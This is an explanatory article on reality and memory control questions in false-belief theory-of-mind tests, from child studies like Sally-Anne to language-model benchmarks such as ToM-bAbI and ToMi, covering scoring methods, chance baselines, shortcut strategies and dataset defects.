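# Reality and memory control questions in theory-of-mind tests of language models

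## The false-belief task and the questions asked beside it

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel, and to predict from this what they will do. Since the early 1980s psychologists have tested it with short stories in which a character holds a mistaken belief. The belief must be mistaken because a child with no idea of belief can still predict what a well-informed character will do from how things actually are. That method gives the wrong answer only when the character's belief differs from reality. More recently researchers have given the same stories to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time.

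Besides asking about the character's belief, the experimenter often asks where the object really is and where it was at first. Nearly all children answer these extra questions correctly, but a language model may not.

### The Sally-Anne story

In the best-known version, Sally has a basket and Anne has a box. Sally puts a marble in the basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to the box. Sally comes back and wants her marble.

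The belief question is "Where will Sally look for her marble?", and the right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move it. The reality question is "Where is the marble really?" (in the box). The memory question is "Where was the marble in the beginning?" (in the basket). Some experimenters ask what Sally thinks instead of where she will look. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies of children and found no significant difference between asking where a character will look and asking what the character will think, say or know.

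Because Sally misses the move, this is a false-belief condition. If she stayed and watched Anne move the marble, she would correctly believe that it is in the box, and the story would be a true-belief condition.

Sally's belief about where the marble is is a first-order belief. A second-order belief is a belief about somebody else's belief, as in "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" In the original story, the answer to this question is also the basket, since Anne knows that Sally was out. The answers differ if Sally secretly watches through the keyhole, because she will look in the box while Anne still expects her to look in the basket.

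| Question | Sally is away | Sally openly watches |
|---|---|---|
| First-order belief: where will Sally look? | Basket | Box |
| Second-order belief: where does Anne think Sally will look? | Basket | Box |
| Reality: where is the marble really? | Box | Box |
| Memory: where was the marble in the beginning? | Basket | Basket |

### The first experiments with children

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the design in *Beliefs about beliefs* (1983), whose abstract appears in the *Theory of Mind* entry of PsychTable, an online catalogue of psychological traits. In their story, a boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it while he is gone. Children aged three to nine watched two such sketches and had to point to where the character would look. None of the 3–4-year-olds pointed correctly both times, compared with 57% of the 4–6-year-olds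 and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds.

Wimmer and Perner also checked whether the children who answered wrongly had forgotten the story. When 4–6-year-olds made an error, they had forgotten the chocolate's first location in only about 20% of cases. Forgetting could explain those errors, but in the rest the child remembered where the chocolate had been and still did not predict that Maxi would look there.

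Two years later Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, turned the design into the Sally-Anne story, which they acted out with dolls. They wanted to know whether autistic children have a specific difficulty with beliefs rather than a general difficulty following stories and answering questions. They tested 20 autistic children, 14 children with Down's syndrome and 27 typically developing preschool children. Each child first had to say which doll was which. The experimenter then ran the story twice, and the second time the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket, so the child had three places to point to.

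| Group | Children | Belief question passed | Reality question passed | Memory question passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typically developing | 27 | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Down's syndrome | 14 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Autistic | 20 | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The two right-hand columns show that all 61 children knew where the marble was and where it had been, so the 16 autistic children who failed the belief question did not fail because they lacked either fact. All 16 pointed to the marble's real location. General ability could not explain the gap either, because the autistic group had a higher average mental age than the other two. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that most of these children could not attribute to Sally a belief that differed from what they themselves knew.

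The four autistic children who passed "Where will Sally look?" might still have failed a question about second-order belief, meaning what one person thinks another believes. *The autistic child's theory of mind*, a 1989 follow-up, tested second-order belief in autistic children who could manage first-order beliefs. They did much worse than the comparison groups.

Children in later studies also did worse on belief questions than on memory and reality questions. In *Mental files theory of mind*, children heard two stories about a boy called Max and answered the memory question, then the reality question, then the belief questions. They got 96% of the memory and reality questions right. Of the 129 children, 27 got the first-order belief question wrong in both stories, and another 70 got it right at least once but failed both second-order questions.

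### Leaving out children who fail a control question

The reality and memory questions are control questions, meant to show that the child understood the story. The usual rule is that a belief answer counts only if the child also got the control questions right. *Theory of Mind in Pre-school Aged Children*, a study that used the Maxi story, applied this rule. If a child fails a control question, the experimenter draws no conclusion about whether that child understands belief. In the 1985 experiment, the rule excluded no answers because every child answered the control questions correctly.

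When deciding which results to pool, Wellman and colleagues reasoned that a child's answer to the belief question is unclear if the child cannot remember the key information, does not know where the object is, or lacks the language to answer a parallel question. They had 591 sets of results, each from one group of children given one version of the task, after excluding nine sets in which under 60% of the children got the control questions right or the experimenters had dropped at least 40% of the children. For the main analysis, they kept only the 479 sets in which more than 80% of the children passed the control questions and fewer than 20% had been dropped. In the sets that asked about another person's belief, children answered 98% of control questions correctly on average.

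The limit on dropouts guards against bias from the exclusion rule. If a third of the children miss a control question and the experimenter discards them, the remaining two thirds are probably the better listeners, and their score on the belief question no longer represents the whole group. Usually, few children are excluded. In *Computerized False Belief Tasks Impact Mentalizing Ability in People with Williams Syndrome*, the comparison groups of healthy 3- and 4-year-olds answered the memory question correctly 89% and 100% of the time, respectively, when the object changed places.

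The rule needs some adapting for language models. A child hears one or two stories, but a single model may answer hundreds, so it makes more sense to discard the story than the respondent. If the model gets the marble's location wrong, the researcher can't conclude anything definite about belief from its answer about Sally in that story. The researcher should also report how many stories were discarded, for the same reason that Wellman and colleagues counted the children who were dropped.

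### Reality bias and the curse of knowledge

In the pooled results, children aged 41 months or younger scored significantly below the 50% expected from guessing between two places on the belief question. They fairly consistently said that Maxi would look where the chocolate actually was.

Wrong answers to the false-belief question may reflect what psychologists call reality bias or the curse of knowledge. Reality bias is the tendency to answer a question about a belief or a record with the true current state. The term describes a direction of error, and it can apply to things without minds, such as an outdated photograph. The curse of knowledge is the narrower difficulty of setting aside what you know when you judge what a less informed person knows or believes. Adults have it too, in a milder form. For example, someone who knows the answer to a riddle tends to overestimate how many other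 people will get it. The curse of knowledge can cause a reality bias in answers about Sally, but a reality bias can also have other causes.

A respondent, child or model, who is asked only where Sally will look may answer "box" for reasons other than a failure to understand false belief. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the child also has to follow two characters through a narrative, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both where the object was and where it is now. A respondent who has forgotten the basket can only name the box. One who missed the sentence about Sally leaving the room has good reason to say "box", since they would think she saw the move. Another may have taken the question to mean where Sally ought to look, and a respondent who guesses between the two locations will say "box" half the time.

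None of these errors is a curse of knowledge, and some do not even involve knowing where the marble is. Both explanations require that the respondent has the true location in mind and that it displaces the answer about Sally, so neither can apply unless the respondent answers the reality question correctly. A correct answer to the memory question then rules out the possibility that the respondent had forgotten the marble's original location. Neither question checks whether the respondent noticed that Sally was out of the room, so a respondent can answer both correctly and still have missed her absence.

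A respondent who gets both controls right and the belief question wrong may have no notion of a belief that differs from the facts, or may have the notion but be distracted by knowing the facts. Some experiments try to reduce this distraction by having somebody use up the chocolate before the child hears the belief question. Wellman and colleagues found that this multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.17. But it helped children of different ages by about the same amount, and children still went from mostly wrong to mostly right between three and five. They took this as evidence that children's concept of belief changes in those years, which would mean that distraction by the facts explains only part of the children's difficulty.

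### Control questions and control conditions

The word "control" has a second use in this research. A control question keeps the story and changes the question. A control condition changes the story and keeps the belief question, and the true-belief version, in which Sally watches the move, is the standard example. (The children with Down's syndrome in the 1985 experiment were a control group, which is a third thing again.)

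Control questions test whether the respondent knows the facts about the marble. In the true-belief condition, the only change is that Sally watches the marble being moved, so it tests whether the answer about her depends on what she saw. Always naming the first location is one of several shortcuts that produce correct answers without any thought about Sally. A respondent who does this gets the belief question right in the original story but wrong when Sally watches the move.

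A wrong answer in a control condition can be as hard to interpret as a wrong answer to the belief question. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) discuss the finding that many children begin to fail the true-belief control, which younger children pass, at around the age when they begin to pass the false-belief version. One explanation is that the question is too easy. Everyone present has just watched the object move, so an older child may suspect that an adult who asks where Sally will look wants a less obvious answer.

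### Scoring a language model

Children point or speak. With a language model the researcher has a choice, and the choice affects the score.

In the first method, the researcher gives the model the story and a question, then grades its written answer, which may be free text or a choice among lettered options. Many researchers first tell the model to reason step by step. The second method uses the model's probabilities instead of a written answer. The researcher gives the model the story followed by an unfinished sentence, "Sally will look for the marble in the", and compares the probabilities the model assigns to "basket" and "box". The word with the higher probability counts as the answer.

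The two methods can give different results. Suppose the model gives "basket" a probability of 0.30 and "box" 0.20, with the other 0.50 spread over words like "room" and "place". The model passes by the second method, and the size of its preference is the logarithm of the ratio, ln(0.30/0.20) ≈ 0.41, where zero would mean no preference. But if the researcher sampled the next word from those probabilities, it would be "basket" only three times in ten.

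Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, compared these methods on 400 questions from ToMi, a collection of computer-generated stories much like Sally and Anne's. The OpenAI model text-davinci-003 scored 67% by highest probability, 67% with lettered options and 71% when it reasoned first. On a different test, about everyday social situations, the same model scored 55%, 60% and 68% by the same three methods, while GPT-4 did worse with step-by-step reasoning (72%) than without it (79%). These models are now several years old, but a difference of a few points between two studies may still come from the scoring.

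Chance level also differs in each case. With two completions to compare, a model with no relevant information should be right on half the stories, provided the researcher has made each word the correct answer equally often. "Box" is a common word, and a model might favour it after any sentence of this kind. If the marble starts in the basket in every story, this tendency looks like a reality bias. If the marble starts in the box in half the stories, a model relying only on this tendency averages 50% accuracy.

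Free written answers have no fixed chance level. A model that picks one of the two containers at random will get half right, but a model may also name neither and write "in the room" or ramble. Among the 15 models that Shapira and colleagues tested, j2-grande scored 50% on ToMi and j2-grande-instruct scored 0%. Guessing at random between two places does not produce a score of 0%, and j2-grande-instruct also scored 6% and 8% on two unrelated tests. Its output most likely did not take the form of an answer, so its ToMi score is very weak evidence of how well it tracks beliefs.

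A 50% baseline can also be too low. Always giving the most frequent answer in the ToMi sample scored 56%, so j2-grande did worse than a method that ignores the story. The baseline is much lower if a story counts only when every answer is right, because three independent guesses between two containers are all correct one time in eight. A percentage on the belief, reality or memory question means little without knowing which of these baselines applies.

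## What a correct answer about reality or memory shows

### What each question demands

A respondent can answer the reality question from one sentence of the story, where Anne puts the marble in the box, and the memory question from another, where Sally puts it in the basket. To answer the belief question, the respondent has to work out where Sally thinks the marble is, based on what she saw and what she missed.

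| Demand | Reality | Memory | False belief (Sally is away) | True belief (Sally watches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the story | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the latest location | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Keep an earlier location | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Link a location to a person | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The false-belief question has more in common with the memory question than with the reality question. A respondent who follows what Sally saw does not need to know where the marble ended up, because "basket" is the right answer wherever Anne put it. Neither control question involves the last demand in the table.

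A correct answer to the reality question also doesn't guarantee that the respondent has retained the object's first location. Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, trained four kinds of neural network, all much simpler than today's chatbots, on computer-generated stories about objects moving between containers. When a story contained several episodes, every network scored above 95% on the reality question and below 95% on the memory question. The lowest memory score was 35%, on one type of story. Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, retested three of these kinds of network and attributed most of the memory errors to story length, because the sentence giving the first location could be further back than a network could store.

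### Strategies in the one-move story

A respondent may get several of these questions right with a simple strategy that ignores what Sally saw. The next table compares the results of four such strategies in the one-move story with the results of tracking what each person saw.

| Strategy | Reality (box) | Memory (basket) | False belief (basket) | True belief (box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the current location | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
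| Always name the first location | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Name the last-mentioned location | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name the first location whenever the question mentions a person | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Track what each person saw | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The third row depends on the story ending with Anne putting the marble in the box, so a different wording could reverse it. The fourth row depends on the respondent knowing the facts and using them to answer the reality and memory questions, which don't mention anybody.

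The memory and false-belief columns are identical because both questions have the same answer, "basket". The same is true of Nematzadeh and colleagues' answer key for their own stories, where the first container is correct for both memory and false belief, and the second for both reality and true belief. A correct memory answer therefore shows that the word "basket" was available to the respondent. This helps to interpret a wrong belief answer but adds very little to a right one, because a respondent who always names the first location would pass both questions.

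A model that can produce the right word may still fail to choose it over another. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, told models that Ben thinks a cup is blue and that Anna knows it is red, then asked what colour Anna thinks Ben thinks it is. A small model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 28%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two colours, because it tended to pick the cup's real colour. When the text contained only one colour, the same model scored 94%.

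The reality question does more to support a correct belief answer. A respondent who overlooks the sentence in which Anne moves the marble will think it is still in the basket and say that Sally will look there. That answer is correct, but only because the respondent missed the event that makes Sally's belief false. The same respondent will get the reality question wrong, which is why Le and colleagues argue that a correct false-belief answer means something only if the reality answer is also correct. Passing both questions also requires naming two different locations, which rules out always giving the same one.

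Someone who names the first location whenever the question mentions a person passes all three questions of the original Sally-Anne test, and fails only when a true-belief condition is added.

Some evidence suggests that models default to early locations. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) tested models on stories about people moving between rooms and reports that their most common error was naming the first place where the characters were together. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made this error far more often than the other models on second-order questions. Naming the first meeting place differs slightly from naming an object's first location, but a model with that habit could do well on a one-move story without tracking anyone's beliefs.

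### A story with two moves

Adding a second move gives the memory, belief and reality questions different answers. Sally puts the marble in the basket, and Anne moves it to the box while Sally watches. Sally then leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a drawer. The answer to the memory question is still the basket, but the answer to the belief question is now the box, and the answer to the reality question is the drawer.

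A wrong answer to the belief question is now also more informative. "Drawer" suggests a reality bias or a tendency to name the last place mentioned, while "basket" suggests a tendency to name the first location.

Psychologists have used stories like this to test whether young children follow a different strategy, perceptual access reasoning. A child using it reasons that Sally did not see the move, so she does not know where the marble is, so she will look in the wrong place. In the one-move story the only wrong place is the basket, so the child passes. The child also passes the true-belief condition, reasoning that Sally saw the move and so should look in the right place. A child using this strategy therefore passes every column of the table above without ever working out where Sally thinks the marble is. With two moves there are two wrong places, and the child has to guess between them.

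| Strategy | Belief answer after one move | Belief answer after two moves |
|---|---|---|
| Always name the current location | Box (wrong) | Drawer (wrong) |
| Always name the first location | Basket (right) | Basket (wrong) |
| Name the last-mentioned location | Box (wrong) | Drawer (wrong) |
| Name the first location whenever the question mentions a person | Basket (right) | Basket (wrong) |
| Assume that Sally will be wrong because she did not see | Basket (right) | Basket or box (a guess) |
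| Track what each person saw | Basket (right) | Box (right) |

Pesch, Semenov and Carlson (2020), in *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, gave 4- and 5-year-olds a three-box story. Anna watches her dad put a chocolate bar in a blue box and then move it to a red one. She leaves, and he moves it to a white box. The children got 99% of the control questions right, and both age groups scored well above chance on an ordinary two-box story.

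| Where will Anna look? | 4-year-olds (41) | 5-year-olds (42) |
|---|---|---|
| Red box (her belief) | 29% | 57% |
| Blue box (first location) | 63% | 33% |
| White box (reality) | 7% | 9% |

Most of the 4-year-olds could say where the chocolate had been at each stage and still chose the first box. Perceptual access reasoning explains why so few chose the white box, but not why they chose the blue box so much more often than the red one. If these children were guessing between two wrong places, they should have chosen each about equally often. The wording may have contributed, since the experimenter asked where Anna would "first look" shortly after asking where Dad had put the chocolate "first". Limited working memory could also explain this, but once Pesch and colleagues controlled for age, children with better working memory did not do significantly better on this story.

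The two-move story also allows shortcuts. A respondent could always name the place before the last one, or the place where the marble was when somebody last left the room. Le and colleagues showed that a rule like the second, which ignored who had left, correctly answered every first-order belief question in an earlier collection of stories.

Giving the same location for every person's belief fails when the people in a story leave at different times. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) wrote such a story, with three people and three containers, in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*. One person leaves before the object is first moved, another leaves after that move, and the third then moves it again alone. Each ends up with a different belief about where the object is. Sclar and colleagues used the story for second-order questions and for third-order ones, which add a further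 layer of belief, but it would work equally well for first-order questions.

They also wrote a story with three moves and four containers, in which one character leaves after the first move. The first container is never the right answer to a belief question about this story, so GPT-4 cannot have scored 97% by naming it. A GPT-3 model they had trained on ToMi scored 98.5% on ToMi's own questions but only 32% on this story. Its high score on ToMi evidently depended on the structure of those stories.

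### Order of mention

The usual Sally-Anne story begins by saying that Sally has a basket and Anne has a box. The basket, where the marble starts, is therefore the first container mentioned, and the box, where the marble ends up, is often the last. A model that tends to pick the first-mentioned container will seem to understand false belief, and one that tends to pick the last-mentioned container will seem to have a reality bias.

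A model can also answer the control questions correctly by using the order of the containers in the story. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, looked for simple rules that would answer the questions in existing tests. On ToMi, naming the last container was correct for every question containing "really" or "now", and naming the first container was correct for 98% of questions containing "beginning". A model that had learned these rules could pass both the reality and memory controls without tracking the object. In ExploreToM, another collection of generated stories, naming the most recently mentioned container was correct for 72% of the container questions.

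A researcher can separate the order in which a text mentions two containers from the order in which the object is in them by mentioning one container for an unrelated reason. In a story from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* by Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), Sean puts his book in a box and picks up a sweater from a basket, so the text mentions the basket before the book has been in it. They wrote 12 stories in 16 versions each, for a total of 192 passages. The versions varied which location the text mentioned first, which it mentioned last, whether Sean saw the book move, and whether the final sentence was about what he thought or where he went. Every passage mentioned each location twice, so a model couldn't answer by counting mentions either.

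GPT-3 favored the first-mentioned location. When the book's starting location came first in the text, the model's log-odds for that location rose by 1.32, which multiplies the odds by about 3.7. Which location was mentioned most recently made no significant difference. If the starting location had come first in every passage, this preference would have raised GPT-3's false-belief score and lowered its true-belief score. With the order balanced, its answers still depended on whether Sean had seen the move, and it chose the right location 74.5% of the time. It answered both the memory question and the reality question correctly for 86% of passages. GPT-3 is now an old model, but *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models with publicly available parameters on the same 192 passages.

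Even if a researcher balances the order, reporting only the average can hide an order effect. In another of their tests, Steele and colleagues described two people painting a cup different colours while an observer saw only one of them, and asked what colour the observer thought the cup was. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 87% overall, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on whether the observer saw the first painter or the last. It must have been almost perfect in one order and only a little above 70% in the other. The three models with 7 billion parameters each did about equally well in both orders.

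### The chance of passing by guessing

If a respondent guesses independently among n places on each of k questions, the chance of getting every question right is (1/n)^k. For the three questions (reality, memory and belief) about the one-move story, which has two places, this is (1/2)^3, or one in eight, as already mentioned. With three places in the two-move story, it is (1/3)^3, or one in 27.

These figures are too low for a respondent who knows the facts and is unsure only about Sally's belief. That respondent always passes both controls, so its chance of passing all three questions equals its chance of getting the belief question right. Some of the strategies do not involve luck.

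| Respondent | Chance of passing all three questions, one move | Chance of passing all three questions, two moves |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses every answer | 1/8 | 1/27 |
| Knows the facts and guesses about Sally | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Knows the facts and assumes that Sally will be wrong | 1 | 1/2 |
| Knows the facts and names the first location for any person | 1 | 0 |

Extra answer options do not make guessing harder if the test-taker can rule them out. In a story from *CogToM* (2026), Xiaoming and Xiaogang find a cabbage in a handbag, and Xiaogang moves it to a backpack while Xiaoming is out of the room. The options for where Xiaoming will look are the backpack, a briefcase, a plastic bag and the handbag. A blind guess is right one time in four. But the story never mentions a plastic bag, and the cabbage was never in the briefcase, so anyone who has followed where the cabbage went can rule out both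 and has a one-in-two chance of guessing right.

Using more stories makes a high score by luck less likely. Someone who guesses between two places gets at least eight out of ten belief questions right about 5.5% of the time, and with three places this falls to about 0.3%. But a respondent who always names the first location will be right in every one-move story, however many the test includes.

The same problem arises when a researcher requires several correct answers about one story. Le and colleagues proposed asking six questions about each ToMi story (reality, memory and four about belief) and counting the story as correct only if the model got all six right. They called the proportion of such stories joint accuracy. Guessing between two containers would give a joint accuracy of (1/2)^6, or about 1.6%. Their simple rules, which use cue words and the order of events but ignore which character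 did what, reached 36.5%. A model can therefore score more than twenty times the guessing rate without tracking any character.

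## Reality and memory questions in ToM-bAbI and ToMi

ToMi is the third in a series of computer-generated datasets, and the first had no reality or memory questions. All three copy the format of bAbI, a set of toy reading exercises from Facebook. In bAbI, a program reads a few short sentences, such as "Mary travelled to the office", and answers a question like "Where is Mary?" in one word.

### Belief questions without controls

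In *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?*, Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths (2017) tested a memory network, which stores each sentence of a story separately and learns which ones to use for a given question. They generated stories by fixing a sequence of events and filling it with randomly chosen people, objects and containers. The test had true-belief and false-belief stories, and the question was always where Sally searched for the milk. The true-belief stories served as a control, but there were no questions about where the milk was or had been.

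Some of the training stories stated outright what Sally believed. A network trained only on these stories passed the false-belief test and failed the true-belief test. Grant and colleagues concluded that it had learned to find the sentence containing Sally's name and a container. In both tests that sentence is "Sally placed the milk in the pantry", which gives the right answer only if Sally doesn't see the milk being moved to the fridge.

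They also trained the network on an equal mixture of true-belief and false-belief stories just like those in the test, but its median accuracy was still only about 55% on each type. A reality question would have helped show whether the network failed to track who saw the move or where the milk was, since either failure could produce that score.

The network did much better with a separate memory for each character, containing only the sentences that character had witnessed. After training on a mixture of all the story types, it got nearly every answer right in both tests. But the researchers had labelled every sentence with the characters who witnessed it, so the network didn't have to work that out from the story.

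### Four kinds of question in ToM-bAbI

A year later, Nematzadeh and colleagues objected that a correct answer to a single question does not show that a model has tracked the state of the world. Their own dataset, which later researchers call ToM-bAbI, has memory, reality, first-order belief and second-order belief questions, with only one question per story.

ToM-bAbI has one template each for true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief stories. In the second-order template, Sally leaves, Anne moves the milk and leaves too, and then Sally comes back. The containers are transparent, so Sally sees the milk in its new place, but Anne doesn't know that Sally has seen it.

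In the easy version of the dataset, each story has one episode, and the best run of each network answered every question correctly. In the harder version, each test story has four episodes followed by one question. The next table gives the results for the false-belief episodes. The researchers set the pass mark at 95% and published exact figures only for lower scores.

| Network | Reality | Memory | First-order belief | Second-order belief |
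|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network | Pass | 94.3% | 17.3% | Pass |
| Memory network with a memory per character | Pass | 90.5% | 56.4% | 92.5% |
| Entity network | Pass | 76.1% | Pass | Pass |
| Relation network | Pass | 78.5% | Pass | Pass |

The entity network and the relation network passed both belief questions but failed the memory question. The usual exclusion rule would be too strict here because the belief question depends on more recent events than the memory question does, and Le and colleagues attributed most of the memory errors to story length.

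Nematzadeh and colleagues explained the memory errors differently. Since each control question can be answered from a single sentence, they argued that the networks could not represent two locations for the same object. On this view, the networks have difficulty both remembering where the milk used to be and representing where Sally thinks it is because each location conflicts with the current one.

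But the length of the stories caused at least some of the belief errors. When the researchers cut the memory network's storage from 50 sentences to 10, its best score on the first-order false-belief question rose from 5.1% to 97.5%. The network then held two episodes at most, so it had fewer irrelevant containers to choose from. Performance on the reality question had not revealed this problem, because the network could answer that question correctly even with all 50 sentences in storage.

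The relation network's figures need caution. Its overall accuracy was 94.3%, but its memory scores were 40% on the true-belief episodes and 35% on the second-order false-belief episodes. If all 12 combinations of episode and question counted equally, its average could be at most 84% given its published failures.

The plain memory network also did better on second-order questions than on first-order ones, the reverse of what psychologists find in people. Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models*, traced this to the word "exited". The answer to the second-order question is the second container if nobody exits and the first container if somebody does, so the presence or absence of that word determines the answer. The first-order question, however, has different answers in two kinds of story that both contain "exited". The network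 gave weight to the sentences about people leaving when it answered second-order questions, but its weighting for first-order questions was the same for every story type.

Burns and colleagues then changed the answer key so that the second container was also correct in false-belief stories, and their networks got every first-order question right. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because the second container was now the right answer in all three kinds of story.

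### From ToM-bAbI to ToMi

The cue-word rules of Le and colleagues, which fail on most ToMi stories, answer every question in ToM-bAbI.

| Word in the question | Container to name |
|---|---|
| "beginning" | The first one the object was in |
| "really" | The last one the object was in |
| "look" | The one it was in when somebody last exited, or the last one if nobody did |
| "think" | The one it was in when somebody first exited, or the last one if nobody did |

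The rules for "beginning" and "really" are fair ways to answer the control questions. The other two rules work only because each template has a fixed order of events, in which the same character always leaves before the move.

To build ToMi, Le and colleagues replaced the separate templates with one random generator and selected a balanced set of true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief stories from its output. They added characters who play no part in events and remarks such as "Oliver dislikes the kitchen". They also shuffled the order in which people leave, return and move things. Every story came with all six questions, which covered the beliefs of both main characters. They then trained three of the earlier kinds of network on the new stories.

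| Question | Memory network | Relation network | Entity network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 98.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Reality | 93.4% | 100% | 100% |
| First-order, true belief | 85.5% | 96.4% | 94.3% |
| First-order, false belief | 12.6% | 10.4% | 55.0% |
| Second-order, true belief | 82.7% | 95.4% | 85.1% |
| Second-order, false belief | 17.3% | 17.8% | 36.6% |

When Le and colleagues ran the memory network on the longer ToM-bAbI stories, it scored only 71.9% on memory questions. On ToMi, the networks found the control questions easy and the false-belief questions hard, as three-year-olds do. Two of the networks got about nine in ten first-order false-belief questions wrong, far worse than guessing between two containers, which suggests that they usually named the object's current location.

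The training procedure also seems to matter a great deal. On the multi-episode ToM-bAbI stories, a memory network trained by Le and colleagues scored 98.6% on first-order questions. A year earlier, the same kind of network had scored 17.3% on the false-belief questions among them. Le and colleagues suspected that they had tuned their network more thoroughly, but corresponding with the earlier team did not establish whether this explained the difference.

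### GPT-3 on ToMi

The networks described so far had all been trained on thousands of stories like the ones in the test. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) instead gave ToMi to GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI, with only 2, 4, 8, 16 or 24 solved examples before each question. They tested three sizes of the model, Ada (the smallest), Curie and Davinci (the largest), and counted the answer with the highest probability as the model's answer.

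The test had 1,861 questions. Of these, 519 were factual (278 memory and 241 reality) and 1,342 were about beliefs (778 about true beliefs and 564 about false ones).

| Model | Factual questions | Belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Davinci | 90–100% | 55–60% |
| Curie | Nearly perfect at best | 55% at most |
| Ada | Poor | 55% at most |

Ada also struggled to say where the object was, so its belief score isn't evidence of a specific problem with beliefs. Davinci's results look like a clear dissociation between factual and belief questions, and its belief score is even weaker than it seems. Its best result was only two points above the 58% that a model would get by always naming the object's current location, which is right for all 778 true-belief questions and wrong for all 564 false-belief questions.

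Davinci's errors suggest that it sometimes did something like this. Its accuracy on true-belief questions peaked with four examples, which Sap and colleagues attribute to a tendency to default to the most recently mentioned location. In one story, James leaves the playroom, Jackson moves the beans from a treasure chest to the pantry, and James then goes into the living room. Given 16 examples, Davinci said that James would look in the pantry. It also did worse on second-order questions than on first-order ones.

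The examples may partly explain the gap between the factual and belief scores. Sap and colleagues chose examples of the same type as the question, so the answer was always the original location in the examples for memory questions and always the final location in those for reality questions. A model could copy that pattern. The examples for belief questions were half true-belief and half false-belief, so they had no such pattern.

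In March 2023 Sap and colleagues added results for newer OpenAI models, tested on 400 questions with no examples. GPT-3.5-Turbo got 60% of the belief questions right and GPT-4 got 59%. The newer models improved on GPT-3 only on the factual questions. Sap and colleagues also warned that the test questions might have been in the newer models' training data.

### Ambiguous rooms and wrong labels

ToMi also has defects. In one story, Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard, and an object is in a basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver then moves the object to another container. ToMi counts the basket as the correct answer to where Ethan thinks the object is, but the story never gives the basket's location.

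Sclar and colleagues point out that the reader has to infer the basket's location and what Ethan saw. Oliver is in the front yard and moved the object, which was in the basket, so the basket must be in the front yard and Ethan must have seen the object in it. The reader must also assume that nobody changes rooms unless the story mentions it.

People do not always reason this way. Sclar and colleagues gave the story to 20 people in two versions. 80% of the answers agreed with ToMi when Oliver moved a hat to a box, but only 20% did when he moved an apple to a pantry. This is probably because a pantry is usually in a kitchen, and Ethan is in the kitchen. The people who answered "pantry" may still have understood false belief.

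The repair adds a sentence, such as "The basket is in the front yard," after each mention of a container. This removes both the ambiguity and the need for additional reasoning.

Some of ToMi's official answers were also wrong. Sap and colleagues noticed that the answer key for certain false-belief questions gave the object's real location instead of where the character believed it was. They removed these questions from their copy, which cut one set from 5,994 items to 5,170. Sclar and colleagues, who describe the faulty items as second-order questions, corrected the labels. Under the faulty key, a model with a reality bias would have gained points on questions meant to detect that bias.

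| Defect | Belief questions | Reality and memory questions |
|---|---|---|
| The story does not say which room a container is in | The reader has to infer what the character saw | The right container is still clear |
| Some labels give the real location | Correct answers count as wrong | Not affected |
| "Where" can mean a room or a container | A true answer can count as wrong | A true answer can count as wrong |
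| The order of containers gives away the answer | Helps with some questions | Helps with nearly all questions |

The last row is the shortcut that Zhong and colleagues found, and the added sentences don't remove it. They may even make the room problem worse. If the story says the basket is in the front yard, "in the front yard" is a true answer to a question about the location of the object in the basket, but ToMi accepts only the container.

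### Nine models on the corrected stories

Sclar and colleagues tested nine models on the corrected stories, with 100 questions of each type and no examples.

| Model | Reality | Memory | First-order true | First-order false | Second-order true | Second-order false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-3B | 14% | 91% | 50% | 33% | 34% | 17% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 69% | 86% | 42% | 35% | 26% | 26% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 86% | 98% | 75% | 25% | 14% | 26% |
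| Flan-T5-XL | 97% | 100% | 97% | 18% | 68% | 56% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 63% | 100% | 84% | 67% | 76% | 39% |
| LLaMA-7B | 37% | 83% | 32% | 66% | 31% | 41% |
| LLaMA-13B | 48% | 90% | 60% | 67% | 53% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 80% | 76% | 66% | 2% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 83% | 73% | 36% | 64% |

Without the reality column, readers could easily mistake LLaMA-7B's higher score on first-order false-belief questions (66%, against 18% for Flan-T5-XL) for a better understanding of false belief. LLaMA-7B also got 83% on memory, 37% on reality and 32% on first-order true belief, as it would if it tended to name the first location. Flan-T5-XL could identify both locations but nearly always gave the current one when asked about a person.

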